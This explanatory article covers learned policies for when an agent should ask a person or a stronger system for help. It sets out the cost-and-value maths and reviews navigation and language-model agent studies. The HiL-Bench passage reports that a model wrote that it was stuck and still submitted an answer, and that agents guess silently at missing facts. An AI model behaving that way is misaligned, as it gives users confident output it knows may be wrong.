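# Learned ask-for-help policies in sequential decision-making agents

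## What is a learned ask-for-help policy?

A learned ask-for-help policy is a rule, fitted to data, for when an agent working through a task step by step should request help from a person or a more capable system. The agent must decide at every step whether to ask, and each request usually takes somebody's time. Researchers have trained such policies for simulated navigation, robots and software agents that run on language models.

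A simulated search for a mug illustrates most of the parts of a learned ask-for-help policy. *Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) placed a household robot, simplified to a moving camera, inside photorealistic models of residential buildings. In the paper's example, a person tells the robot to "find a mug". The robot starts in a bedroom with no map and no sensor for its own position, and gets lost around a bathroom. It comes near a simulated assistant and requests help. The assistant replies with a route to the living room, described in words, and a picture of the place where the route ends. The robot follows the route and continues searching, but gets lost again. After a second request, it reaches the kitchen and stops beside a mug. The assistants were programs that replayed directions people had written earlier for another purpose. In buildings it had not seen before, a robot that could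 ask for help found its object in 47% of tasks, compared with 8% for a robot trained to work without help.

### Agents, rewards and policies

The robot is an agent, a system that observes its situation and chooses actions one after another to reach a goal. The helper is whoever the robot asks, and a request is one act of asking. The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, which here includes the robot's location, the direction of its camera and where the mugs are. The robot's actions are moving to a neighbouring spot, turning the camera, and stopping.

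A reward is a number that scores a step. The designer of a mug search might give 1 when the agent stops beside a mug and 0 at every other step. The return is the sum of the rewards over the task, often with later rewards counted for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a mug found after ten steps adds about 0.60 to the return and one found after twenty adds about 0.36, so wandering lowers the return even when the agent finds a mug.

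The task policy chooses the ordinary actions, while the asking policy decides at each step whether to make a request. Nguyen and Daumé gave each its own neural network, and their asking policy could only request help or do nothing. A single policy can also do both jobs. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained one for a simulated household robot. At each step, it either picks one of 116 skills, such as going to the coffee table or picking up the apple, or asks a simulated user a question.

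The standard mathematical model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the subject, lists its five components: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the rewards, and the discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

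The mug-seeking robot sees only one camera view, and one corridor may look much like another. Because it can't see the whole state, its problem is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, and it has to act on its history of observations or on a belief, which gives a probability for each state it might be in. A good policy in a POMDP sometimes takes an action purely for the information it brings, and many requests for help are actions of this kind. The hidden part of the state can also include the helper. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) models an exploring robot that can ask a remote operator for waypoints, which are points on the map for it to drive to. The things this robot can't observe directly include the operator's skill level and whether human help would do any good at that moment.

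*A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the action value, or Q-value, as the expected return from taking a given action now and following a given policy afterwards. If an agent knew the action values of walking on and of requesting help, it could decide whether to ask by comparing them. In practice, it has to estimate these values or learn the decision some other way.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error: the agent acts, collects rewards and adjusts its policy to raise the return. Imitation learning instead fits the policy to examples of what a teacher would do in the same situations. Both methods are difficult to apply to asking for help. Trial and error requires more requests than most people would tolerate, which is one reason simulated helpers are so common in this literature. Imitation requires a teacher that can identify when the agent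 should have asked, and small copying errors can lead the agent into situations that the examples never covered.

That last problem is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. The effect can be large. With help available, the mug-seeking robot succeeded in 88% of new tasks in buildings it knew from training, compared with 47% in unfamiliar ones.

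### What a helper can give

The most direct way to help an agent is to show it the right action. In the mathematical setting of *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent sees the action a mentor would take at a given step only if it asks at that step. The mentor is a theoretical assumption, and no person or program plays the role.

A direction leaves more for the agent to work out. One of the simulated assistants tells the mug-seeking robot, "Enter the bedroom and turn left immediately", and the robot must match the words to what its camera shows. The assistants know only certain routes, and following their advice correctly brings the robot closer to a mug, but not necessarily all the way.

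Sometimes an agent has the skills for a task but lacks a fact it needs. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) gives the example of a robot told "Give me the mug" in a room with several mugs. Better vision or planning would not settle which mug the user means, so the robot has to ask, over several turns if necessary, until only one reading of the instruction remains.

In a takeover, the helper chooses the actions for one or more steps. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate professional software, gives the agent a tool named ASK_ACTION. The agent states why it is stuck and what it needs, a human expert carries out the step, and the agent continues from the result. In another mode, the expert watches the agent and takes control without being asked. This is also a takeover, but the expert decides when it happens, so no asking policy is involved.

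The form of help determines what the asking policy has to estimate. If the helper takes over, the value of asking depends on how well the helper can perform that step. If the helper gives a direction, the value also depends on whether the agent can follow it. A fact is worth requesting only if it might change what the agent does next.

Some evidence suggests that agents usually need information, at least when they are language models. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of one such model, project staff recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks. Added context or clarification got the work moving again in 35.2% of cases, and a diagnosis or a change of method did so in 34.7%. People edited part of the work themselves in 3.2% and took over in 0.7%, while the agent recovered alone in 23.0%. These figures rely on memory and count all human interventions, including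 any that the agent had not requested. A robot stuck in a tunnel may well need a different mix of help.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped while working with ordinary users, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. A language model classified the reasons. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%), to request missing passwords or access rights (12%), and to get approval before an action (11%). The last two reasons fit none of the forms above very well, because the agent may know exactly what to do next and lack only the means or the permission.

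### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent that asks for too little help makes confident mistakes. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure this with programming and database tasks that each have three to five deliberate gaps, most of which become apparent only after work begins. One database task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining how short a quick stop is. An agent can guess a cutoff, write a query that runs without error and return a plausible count, with nothing in the output to show that it guessed.

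The helper in this benchmark was a language model that held the missing facts and revealed one only when a question specifically targeted it. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026, solved 86% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts. When it had to ask for them, it solved 5%, and its questions uncovered 14% of the gaps. Some failures occur even when a model notices a gap. In 45% of one class of failures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

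An agent that asks too much wastes the helper's time. Jiang and colleagues also point to frustration, disruption of the operator's main task, and alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many alerts stop responding to them properly. Unlimited asking would make many tasks solvable but defeat the purpose of having an agent, so Trinh and colleagues score two proportions together: recall, the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and precision, the share of its questions that concern a real gap. If an agent faces five gaps and resolves four of them with fifty questions, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Their harmonic mean, an average that stays low when either value is low, is 14.5%.

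The two errors, asking needlessly and failing to ask when help is needed, are seldom equally serious. *PACT* (2026), which concerns robots that give people day-to-day assistance, assigns a reward to each of four outcomes. Acting alone when no help was needed earns the most. A necessary question earns slightly less, because each request carries a penalty. A needless question loses only that penalty, whereas skipping a necessary one loses a full point. Designers can also impose a request budget, a hard limit on the number of requests in one task. *Learning to Trust* (2025) combines a penalty with a budget. Each request reduces the agent's reward, and the agent can no longer ask once a counter reaches zero.

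An agent can make the right number of requests but at the wrong times. A robot that waits too long to ask may be beyond rescue by the time the operator responds, while an agent that asks immediately may request an answer it could have found itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model of an agent that can search for a missing piece of information or ask a person with limited attention. In this model, the best plan is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask. While the person is unavailable, the agent keeps searching as long as another attempt is worthwhile.

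### Asking while learning and asking while working

Answers can serve two purposes. When an agent asks while learning, the answers improve its task policy, so it does better next time. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) describes SPARQ, a method in which a simulated robot arm requests corrections from a simulated helper whenever its training progress stalls or worsens. When an agent asks while working, the answer helps it complete the current task but doesn't change its task policy. For example, a robot that reaches the kitchen by following an assistant's directions doesn't become better at navigating.

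A learned ask-for-help policy governs an agent's requests for help while it works on a task. In training, usually with simulated helpers, the agent learns skills that include when to ask and how to use the replies. After training, a request is worthwhile only if it helps with the current task enough to justify asking. It has no extra value if it also teaches the agent something useful for later tasks, and it is wasted if the agent would have succeeded without help.

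Some systems ask for both clarification and correction. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a robot controller that generates several candidate movements and checks their predicted results against the instruction. If more than one candidate seems to fit, the robot asks the user what they meant and continues. If none does, it asks a person to step in and correct its movements, and the researchers later use those corrections to retrain it. Correcting the robot takes far more effort than answering a question, but it may improve the robot's performance on later tasks, while an answer helps only with the current one.

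Claude Code is a large-scale example of an agent that asks real users for help as it works. Anthropic found that it stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging, but an agent that asks more on hard tasks could still ask at the wrong moments, and Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary.

### What "learned" means

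An agent with a learned asking policy learns from outcomes or examples when to ask for help. The usual alternative is a hand-written trigger, such as asking whenever a confidence score falls below a preset number. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues built a hand-written trigger that called the operator when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in over 12 seconds, or when the explored area had not grown for 10 seconds. They tuned these numbers on trial runs, but the form of the rule was fixed in advance, so a robot standing still would raise an alert whether or not an operator could help.

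Their learned policy had no such trigger. They fitted it to records of 134 simulated missions, which showed how much new ground the robot covered after an operator's waypoint and how much it covered alone. The policy learned to estimate the action values of asking and of carrying on. The operators in the training data were mostly simulated, with behaviour modelled on 27 real people. They then tested the policy with 20 other people.

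Nguyen and Daumé trained their robot on examples of when to ask for help. After the robot finished each task, a program with full knowledge of the building marked the steps at which it should have asked. A step qualified if the robot got no closer to its target from then on, or if it was unsure of its next move and favoured a wrong one, provided that it had not already asked at that spot. The robot could not apply these criteria itself because it did not know the building or what would happen later, so it had to learn to predict the marks from what it could see. Nguyen and Daumé still had to set in advance how unsure the robot must be for a step to qualify. Reinforcement learning leaves similar choices to the designer. For example, Jiang and colleagues wrote a reward that gives a robot a point if it calls for help, gets no response and remains stuck, because they judged that the call was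 justified.

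## How can asking be written as an action with a price?

Asking fits into a Markov decision process as one more action. The designer adds "ask" to the ordinary actions, specifies what happens when the agent chooses it, and subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each request. That amount is the price of asking, written c. The agent then needs a policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[task return] − c × E[number of requests],

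where E stands for the expected value, an average over everything that chance might do. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below count later rewards in full.

The rule for asking comes from comparing action values. Write Q(s, a) for the value of an ordinary action a in state s, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. If the agent asks, it pays c and continues with whatever the helper has contributed. Let H(s) be the return it expects from that point on. The action value of asking is then

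Q(s, ask) = H(s) − c.

An optimal policy takes the action with the highest value, so it asks when

H(s) − max Q(s, a) > c,

where the maximum runs over the ordinary actions. The left-hand side is the expected gain from help, and the agent should ask when that gain exceeds the price.

An agent that carries on alone can still ask for help later. Q(s, a) already accounts for those possible requests, so the rule compares asking now with the best alternative, which may be to ask at the next step. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Proactive Service Agents* about agents that offer assistance unprompted, where the value of staying silent includes the option to keep observing and step in later.

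*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) works through a one-step version. A simulated robot arm has just failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask what went wrong. A repair costs 1, plus 10 if it is wrong, and a question costs 3. The helper is a script that names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, acting costs 11 − 10p on average and asking costs 6 − 1.5p, so asking costs less when p is below about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask (5.4 against 7.0), while one that is right 80% of the time should act (3.0 against 4.8).

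The cut-off depends on the price of a question. It falls to 0.24 at a price of 6, and at a price of 10 the robot should never ask. The vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested did not adjust in this way, even when the price changed fourfold.

A fixed confidence threshold, if set correctly, is the right rule for this problem because every failure is equally bad. In a longer task, the stakes usually differ between steps.

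### Two forks

Suppose a robot must pass two forks to reach its goal. Success earns a reward of 1, each request for help subtracts 0.1, and the helper always points to the correct branch. At fork 1, the robot's preferred branch has a 0.6 chance of being right, and a wrong turn only causes a detour that subtracts 0.1. At fork 2, the chance is 0.85, but a wrong turn forfeits the reward for success.

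Working backwards gives the best policy. At fork 2, going on alone is worth 0.85 and asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.90. The robot should ask, because the gain from help, 0.15, exceeds the price of 0.1. Reaching fork 2 is therefore worth 0.90.

At fork 1, going on alone has a 0.4 probability of a detour, for an expected loss of 0.04. That leaves 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86. Asking avoids this loss but subtracts 0.1, which leaves 0.80, so the robot should choose a branch itself.

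| Where the robot asks | Requests | Value before paying for requests | Value at a price of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Fork 1 only | 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Fork 2 only | 1 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Both forks | 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The best policy asks only at the fork where the robot is more confident, and no fixed confidence threshold can produce that behaviour. A threshold of 0.6 or lower never triggers a request, one between 0.6 and 0.85 triggers a request only at fork 1, and a higher one triggers requests at both forks. The best of these three threshold policies has a value of 0.81, and asking only at fork 1 is the worst policy in the table.

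Tang and colleagues give a general condition. A fixed threshold on the probability that help is needed is guaranteed to be optimal only if the value of stepping in rises steadily with that probability and all other factors in the decision are fixed or properly averaged out. The forks don't meet the second requirement, because a mistake is worse at some forks than at others. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise criticize existing methods for either relying on thresholds that need retuning for each task or ignoring differences in stakes. The forks example shows that thresholds can fail, but not how often. Researchers built YRC-Bench, a set of test environments, to study that question empirically.

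### From a price to a budget

A designer may find it easier to limit requests than to price them. The agent then maximises the expected task return subject to at most B requests. It has to track how many requests remain, so *Learning to Trust* includes that count in the state. A request carries no penalty, but it leaves the agent with one fewer to use later.

With a budget of one request, the robot should ask at fork 2, where asking gains 0.15, rather than at fork 1, where it gains 0.04. Its expected return is then 0.96.

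A Lagrange multiplier turns a limit like this into a price. Instead of forbidding requests beyond B, the designer charges λ for each expected request above B and credits λ for each one below it:

maximise E[task return] − λ × (E[number of requests] − B).

The term λB is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Dropping it leaves the original objective with c = λ. The designer must then find a λ at which the best policy uses the budget.

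At the forks, the best achievable return is 0.81 with no requests, 0.96 with one and 1.00 with two, so the first request adds 0.15 and the second 0.04. At any price between 0.04 and 0.15, the robot therefore asks once, at fork 2, just as it does with a budget of one. The multiplier is also called a shadow price because it measures how much a small increase in the budget would add to the return.

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) have a robot ask a person which of two actions they prefer whenever the estimated value of the best available question exceeds a number c, which is roughly the price of asking. They choose c by trying different values in simulation, or on earlier data, until the robot asks about as many questions as they want.

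A price on asking is exactly equivalent to a budget only if the budget limits the average number of requests. Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, proves this for a closely related problem, in which a system buys medical tests before making a diagnosis. When test results take finitely many values, the price corresponds exactly to a limit on expected spending, but not to a limit on spending in every individual case. Under the limit on expected spending, the best policy may have to choose at random between two plans.

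The difference can be large when answers are useful only in combination. In one of Bingham's examples, two facts are each equally likely to be true or false, and the correct choice depends on whether they agree. A robot succeeds half the time with no answers or one, and always with two. If success is worth 1, the best policy asks for both answers when each costs less than 0.25 and for neither when each costs more, so no price makes the robot ask exactly once.

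Suppose this robot has a budget of one request per task. If the limit is hard, it succeeds half the time. If the limit applies only on average, it can ask both questions in half its tasks and none in the rest, and it succeeds 75% of the time. For plans that fix their questions in advance, Bingham also shows that this gap is at most the rise in value between the two spending levels that the averaging combines, one on either side of the budget. Here that rise is 0.5.

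A hard limit also prevents an agent from saving requests on easy tasks to use on difficult ones. The designer may want this, since a person who receives ten questions in an hour is unlikely to care that the monthly average is low. An agent trained with a price can still make those ten requests, so a designer who needs a guarantee also has to add the hard limit.

### Taking over and giving information

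A request can lead the helper to take over or to give the agent information. In the information model, the helper's answer changes the agent's beliefs, and the agent then chooses its own action.

For a takeover lasting one step, the value of asking is the average value of the actions the helper might choose, minus the price:

Q(s, ask) = Σ h(a | s) Q(s, a) − c,

where h(a | s) is the probability that the helper chooses action a. This formula has an awkward consequence. An average can't exceed the largest value it includes, so an agent that knew every action value and could take every action itself would never gain from a takeover. The model makes sense only when the agent lacks something, such as a skill, an observation or an accurate estimate of the action values. In practice, researchers usually take an imperfect task policy as given and compare its expected results with the helper's.

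*Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) studies this problem with a two-layer MDP and an algorithm that learns when to hand control from a machine to a person. The algorithm's average shortfall per learning step, relative to the best switching policy, shrinks towards zero as learning continues. This result assumes that switching doesn't change how the machine or the person behaves, though the paper notes that people often violate this assumption.

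The same structure works when the helper is a stronger model. In *All Language Models Large and Small* (2024), a component called the Switcher decides in each state whether to activate a more capable language model for that step. It uses reinforcement learning to learn which states need the extra capacity.

A handover can also have its own costs and risks. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) compares the expected future costs of human and machine control, then adds the mental effort of switching. A person's attempt to take control may fail, so the gain from a better driver has to be discounted by the chance of failure.

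The information model needs a POMDP, because an answer can change the agent's belief only if the agent is unsure of something. Suppose the agent has belief b and can ask a question whose possible answers are y. After each answer, it updates its belief to b^y using Bayes' rule. The value of information is

VoI = Σ P(y | b) V(b^y) − V(b),

where V(b) is the expected return from acting as well as possible with belief b. If asking leaves the world unchanged and takes no time, the agent should ask now whenever the best question's VoI exceeds its price and no better moment to ask lies ahead.

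An answer that changes no action has no value, even if it removes uncertainty. The value of information therefore differs from information gain, which measures how much uncertainty an answer removes. A correct answer removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty at fork 1 and 0.61 bits at fork 2, but it adds 0.04 to the return at fork 1 and 0.15 at fork 2. An agent that asked where it could learn the most would ask at fork 1, even though a correct answer adds more to the return at fork 2.

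*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds this distinction into an assistant that responds to ambiguous requests. The assistant simulates the outcome of asking a question first and the outcome of acting at once and having the user correct it. When a correction is easy, acting may be better even if the assistant is quite unsure. Fork 1 is such a case, with the detour as the correction.

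The value of a question is hard to measure in most realistic tasks, because nobody knows what the agent would have achieved without the answer. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this difficulty with planning problems that a computer can solve exactly. A solver labels each missing fact with its regret, the loss from deciding without it. The benchmark can then check, without annotators, whether an agent asked about the facts that mattered to its plan.

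### Early robots with human observers

Roboticists were using the information model well before language-model agents existed. *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) studies an extreme case in which the agent receives no observations from the world. At each step, the agent can either act or pay a fixed price to learn its exact state from an oracle, which could be a person or a very accurate sensor. The problem is easier to solve because every action either changes the world or provides information, but never both. The paper's method handled a case with hundreds of thousands of state-action pairs.

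Unlike oracles, people may not answer, and their answers may be wrong. *Modeling humans as observation providers using POMDPs* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2011) and *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) treat people as sources of observations. In the second paper's model, a robot moves through a building and can ask for help only from the person at its current location. That person can tell the robot where it is but not which way to go. Each person has a price, a probability of answering and a probability of being right when they do.

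A robot can average ten readings from a noisy sensor, but a person asked the same question ten times should give the same answer each time. The model therefore has the robot take its best ordinary action if nobody replies.

An answer may also help the robot with later decisions. In the two-fork example, if a single answer at fork 1 settles both forks, perhaps because the helper describes the whole route, asking there is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.90. The previous best plan is still worth 0.86, so the robot should ask immediately.

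The gain from asking at fork 1 has risen from 0.04 to 0.14. It is less than 0.19, the sum of the gains at the two forks, because the robot could always have asked for the second answer later at a price of 0.1. The early answer saves that 0.1 as well as the expected detour.

A confidence threshold of 0.7 now happens to give the best policy. The robot asks at fork 1, becomes certain about fork 2, and does not ask again. In the original problem, the same threshold gave the worst policy, even though the robot arrived at fork 1 with the same confidence. The difference is that an answer can now settle more of the task. A takeover at fork 1 would have this effect only if the robot could infer the rest of the route from watching the helper's choice.

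Computing the full value of an answer requires planning over every later situation and question, which is rarely feasible. Myers and colleagues simplify by assuming that the robot will ask nothing more during the current run. In the example with two facts that matter only together, this assumption would stop the robot from ever asking, because the first answer is useless by itself. Their method also estimates the robot's future return as though the robot would later learn what the person wanted, which errs in the opposite direction. They argue that the two errors partly cancel, and found that the method worked well with both simulated and real people.

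### When the price changes

A fixed price can be inaccurate when one computer system asks another for help, because some requests are more burdensome than others. In *Learning to Ask* (2026), a small language model consults a larger one, and the price is based on the text the larger model generates. That price depends on how the small model phrases its question, so a separate model learns to write questions whose answers fit within a set length. As a result, the decision to ask and the wording of the question can't be optimised independently.

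Sometimes the price depends on the reward the agent expects. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) multiplies the final reward by a discount γ each time the agent gathers more information. In one task, the agent can search for relevant text before it answers a factual question. It should search if γ times its chance of success after searching is at least its chance of success now. With γ at 0.9, the discount for one search reduces the expected reward by 0.09 if the chance of success after searching is 0.9, but by only 0.03 if that chance is 0.3, whereas a subtracted price would be the same in both cases.

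The penalty for using a person's attention is harder to set, partly because interrupting them and having them answer are separate burdens. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* assigns each its own penalty, so an agent that finds the answer before the person looks at its question is penalized only for the notification. An agent can also continue with other parts of its task while it waits, which can make it worthwhile to ask earlier even if the agent is no less certain than before.

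The same paper considers several agents that share one person. A question from one agent may delay an answer to another, so the price of a request depends on what else is waiting. The paper proves that no policy based on each task's state alone is always optimal. Its method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another, and in 864 simulated cases its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum. Its average cost was also 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. People also differ in how much they mind being interrupted, and agents often learn this only after deployment.

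### When the helper is wrong or silent

Suppose the helper at fork 2 is right with probability r. If r is 0.85 or less, the robot has no reason to switch branches when the helper disagrees, so the answer is worth nothing. If r is above 0.85, the robot should follow the helper, and asking is worth r − 0.1, which exceeds 0.85 only if r is above 0.95. A helper who is right 90% of the time is therefore more accurate than the robot but still not worth asking at a price of 0.1.

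Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on how often the helper replies. If the helper at fork 2 is always right but replies only some of the time, and the robot is penalized for every attempt, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a reply exceeds two-thirds. If the robot is penalized only when it gets a reply, any chance is enough. Rosenthal and colleagues penalized only replies, reasoning that a person who does not answer has not been bothered. They acknowledge that this lets a robot take more risks in choosing whom to ask. The assumption seems harder to defend when the request makes a phone buzz during a meeting, which can bother people even if they don't answer.

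Their test problem shows how unreliable helpers can alter the rest of a plan. A robot first chooses between two actions. One takes it to location 2 with probability 0.75 and to location 3 otherwise, and the other reverses these probabilities. The robot must then choose between two moves. The correct move depends on its location and earns a reward of 10, while the wrong one loses 10. Only the person at its location can tell the robot where it is, and an answer reduces the reward by 1.

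If answers are always correct, and the person at location 2 replies 70% of the time and the person at location 3 replies 40% of the time, then heading for location 2 is worth about 6.4 and heading for location 3 about 8.0. Location 3 is the better target even though help is harder to get there, because a robot heading there usually arrives, and getting no reply makes it more likely that it did. If it ends up at location 2 instead, the person there is more likely to reply and correct it.

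A robot rarely knows these probabilities in advance, so Rosenthal and colleagues wrote an algorithm that learns them as the robot works. Starting from the assumption that nobody would reply, it estimated the two reply rates at 67% and 41% over 5,000 simulated runs. The algorithm cannot always recover the true rates, because a robot that is unsure of its location is also unsure who failed to answer.

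*Learning to Trust* makes the helper's reliability part of the hidden state. The helper recommends actions, and a single number controls how strongly it favours good ones. When the number is 0, the recommendations are random. At 1, a helper choosing among actions worth 5, 4 and 3 recommends them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The agent begins with a belief about this number and revises it as recommendations arrive.

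In one experiment, agents chased a moving target on a grid, and a simulated helper gave random recommendations. An agent that assumed the helper was reliable made about 21.6 requests per round and scored −15.0. An agent that learned the helper's reliability made 0.33 requests per round and scored −11.3. An agent that could not ask scored −10.8, so even the agent that learned lost a little by finding out that its helper was useless.

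### What a request is worth

Subtracting a price from a return assumes that both are in the same units. Amato and Brunskill, in *Diagnose and Decide*, state this assumption for medical tests, whose costs have to be comparable with the cost of a wrong decision. Money may serve as the common unit there. For a robot that interrupts an operator, a price of 0.1 implies that ten interruptions are as bad as one failed task, and the designer has to decide whether that is true.

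Tang and colleagues include separate weights for interruptions, questions, mistaken actions and losses of privacy. They recommend either fixing the weights before an experiment or reporting each item in its own units. They also argue that authorisation should not be given a weight. If an agent lacks permission to delete a customer's files, no expected benefit should justify deleting them, and the agent can only ask or leave them alone. This affects a fair number of real requests, since Claude Code often stops to get approval or access rather than advice.

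A designer may not need an exact price. At the original forks, every price between 0.04 and 0.15 leads to the same policy, so an error of a few hundredths in either direction would not change what the robot does. A budget only partly avoids the problem of units, because limiting the robot to one request still implies that the second answer, which would add 0.04 to its return, is not worth another interruption.

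## How did navigation agents learn to ask for directions?

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers tried several ways of training agents to ask for help while navigating simulated buildings. Navigation suited this research because a robot searching an unfamiliar house often gets lost, directions are easy to put into words, and a simulator that holds the floor plan can easily work out a correct answer from any spot. Some agents imitated a teacher program that marked when to ask, while others learned by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each request. Five papers, including *Help, Anna!*, cover most of this work.

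### Copying a teacher that knows the route

*Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) described a problem called VNLA, in which a simulated robot had a limited number of requests for help with tasks such as "Find a pillow in one of the bedrooms". The robot moved through Matterport3D, a set of scans of 90 residential buildings, and saw only what its camera showed. When it asked for help, a program called the advisor worked out the next four actions on the shortest route and put them into a stock phrase such as "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left", which the robot had to carry out itself. Answers could cover about 40% of a task's expected steps, so a 20-step task came with two requests.

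At each step, the task policy first produced tentative probabilities for the next move. The asking policy, a small neural network, then used these probabilities, the camera image and the number of requests left to decide whether to ask for help. If the agent received help, the task policy recomputed its probabilities with the advice added to its instructions.

To train the asking policy, the researchers wrote a teacher program that labelled every step of every training run. It marked a step as "ask now" under any of these conditions:

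- The robot had strayed more than 8 metres from the shortest route.
- The robot was confused, meaning that its probabilities for the next move were close to even.
- The robot had stayed in the same place for the last nine steps.
- The robot had at least as many requests left as steps, so there was no point in saving them.
- The robot was at a goal, but its most likely move was to walk on.

A robot can check whether it is confused, stuck or about to waste its budget. But it would need the floor plan and the true positions of everything in it to know whether it has left the shortest route or already reached the pillow. The teacher had this privileged information during training, but the robot never has it in use. The information is readily available in a simulator. In a real house, someone would have to track the robot and recompute the best route at every step, across roughly 95,000 training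 tasks. This would have to continue as the robot learned, because the labels depend on where its current policy takes it.

If the advisor tells the robot to turn left and it turns right, the rest of the advice becomes wrong. A robot trained to take the best route from its new position would then learn to ignore the advisor. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by having the training program move the robot along the advised route for the four steps after each request. At other times, the robot followed its own policy.

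With help, the robot succeeded in 52.1% of new tasks in buildings it knew from training, compared with 28.4% for a robot that never asked. In new buildings, the success rates were 34.5% with help and 6.4% without. Some of the gain came from good timing. In new buildings, a robot that used its allotted requests at random moments succeeded in 25.1% of tasks, and one that used them all at the start succeeded in 20.0%.

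An appendix to the paper casts doubt on how much the privileged information contributed. When the teacher used only the three conditions that a robot can check for itself, the success rate in new buildings was 35.5%, slightly higher than with all five. With only the two that need the floor plan, it was between 5.6% and 8.8%, depending on how far the robot could stray before the teacher intervened. A hand-written rule could therefore have performed about as well as the learned policy. Nguyen and colleagues attribute these results to the small number of buildings and to how training progressed. By the end, the robot had memorised its training buildings and rarely made mistakes, so it saw few examples of being lost.

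### Predicting the reasons for asking

*Help, Anna!* made help harder to get and use. VNLA's advisor was always available, but Nguyen and Daumé placed simulated assistants around each building, and the robot could ask for help only within 2 metres of one. The assistant chose whichever of its routes came closest to the object. The robot then had a subtask, which was to follow that route using written directions and a picture of the place where it should leave the route.

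The words helped most in new buildings, where the robot succeeded in 45.4% of tasks with words and pictures but 29.9% with pictures alone. In familiar buildings, the gap was about two percentage points, presumably because the robot could recognise the pictured place and already knew the way.

The teacher program labelled a task's steps only after the task was over, because one of its tests was whether the robot would get any closer to its target, and that depended on what the robot did next.

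The robot learned to predict both the teacher's labels and the reasons for them, such as the robot being lost. In familiar buildings, this extra training raised success from 69.5% to 86.1% on a set of validation tasks. In new buildings, success barely changed (45.7% without the extra training and 45.4% with it), but requests per task fell from 8.1 to 4.5. The training seems to have done more to reduce the robot's requests than to improve its navigation.

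Nguyen and Daumé recommend using their second evaluation because, in the first, a robot's behaviour could depend on which other tasks the computer ran alongside it. In the second evaluation, the robot succeeded in 86.7% of test tasks in familiar buildings with help and 17.2% without it. In new buildings, it succeeded in 45.4% with help and 8.1% without it. The success rates with help that they first reported were 88% in familiar buildings and 47% in new ones.

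The learned policy also did better than a simple schedule in new buildings. A robot that asked after every five steps of walking succeeded in 33.6% of tasks with 7.1 requests per task, while the learned policy succeeded in 45.4% with 4.4 requests. In familiar buildings, both succeeded about 87% of the time, but the schedule used more requests. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because Nguyen and Daumé trained a separate robot for each asking rule and had to weaken one part of the training for the simpler rules to keep training from collapsing.

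Following directions better would have helped the learned robot more than asking for them at better times. A robot that perfectly followed the assistants' directions succeeded in 79.0% of tasks in new buildings, so more than half of the learned robot's failures there came from trouble following directions.

### Asking as one more action

In *Just Ask*, Chi, Eric and colleagues (2019) trained a robot to ask for help without a teacher's labels for when to ask. The robot also moved through Matterport3D buildings, but it started with a written description of the route. Such a description can be ambiguous, for example if it sends the robot to a bed without specifying which of two bedrooms to enter. When the robot asked for help, a simulated user gave it the next move on the shortest route.

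The researchers compared two asking policies. One asked whenever the probabilities of the robot's two most likely moves differed by less than a fixed threshold. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, with "ask" as an additional action. The robot earned 2 points for reaching the target, lost 2 for missing it, and lost between 0.1 and 0.5 for each request, depending on the version.

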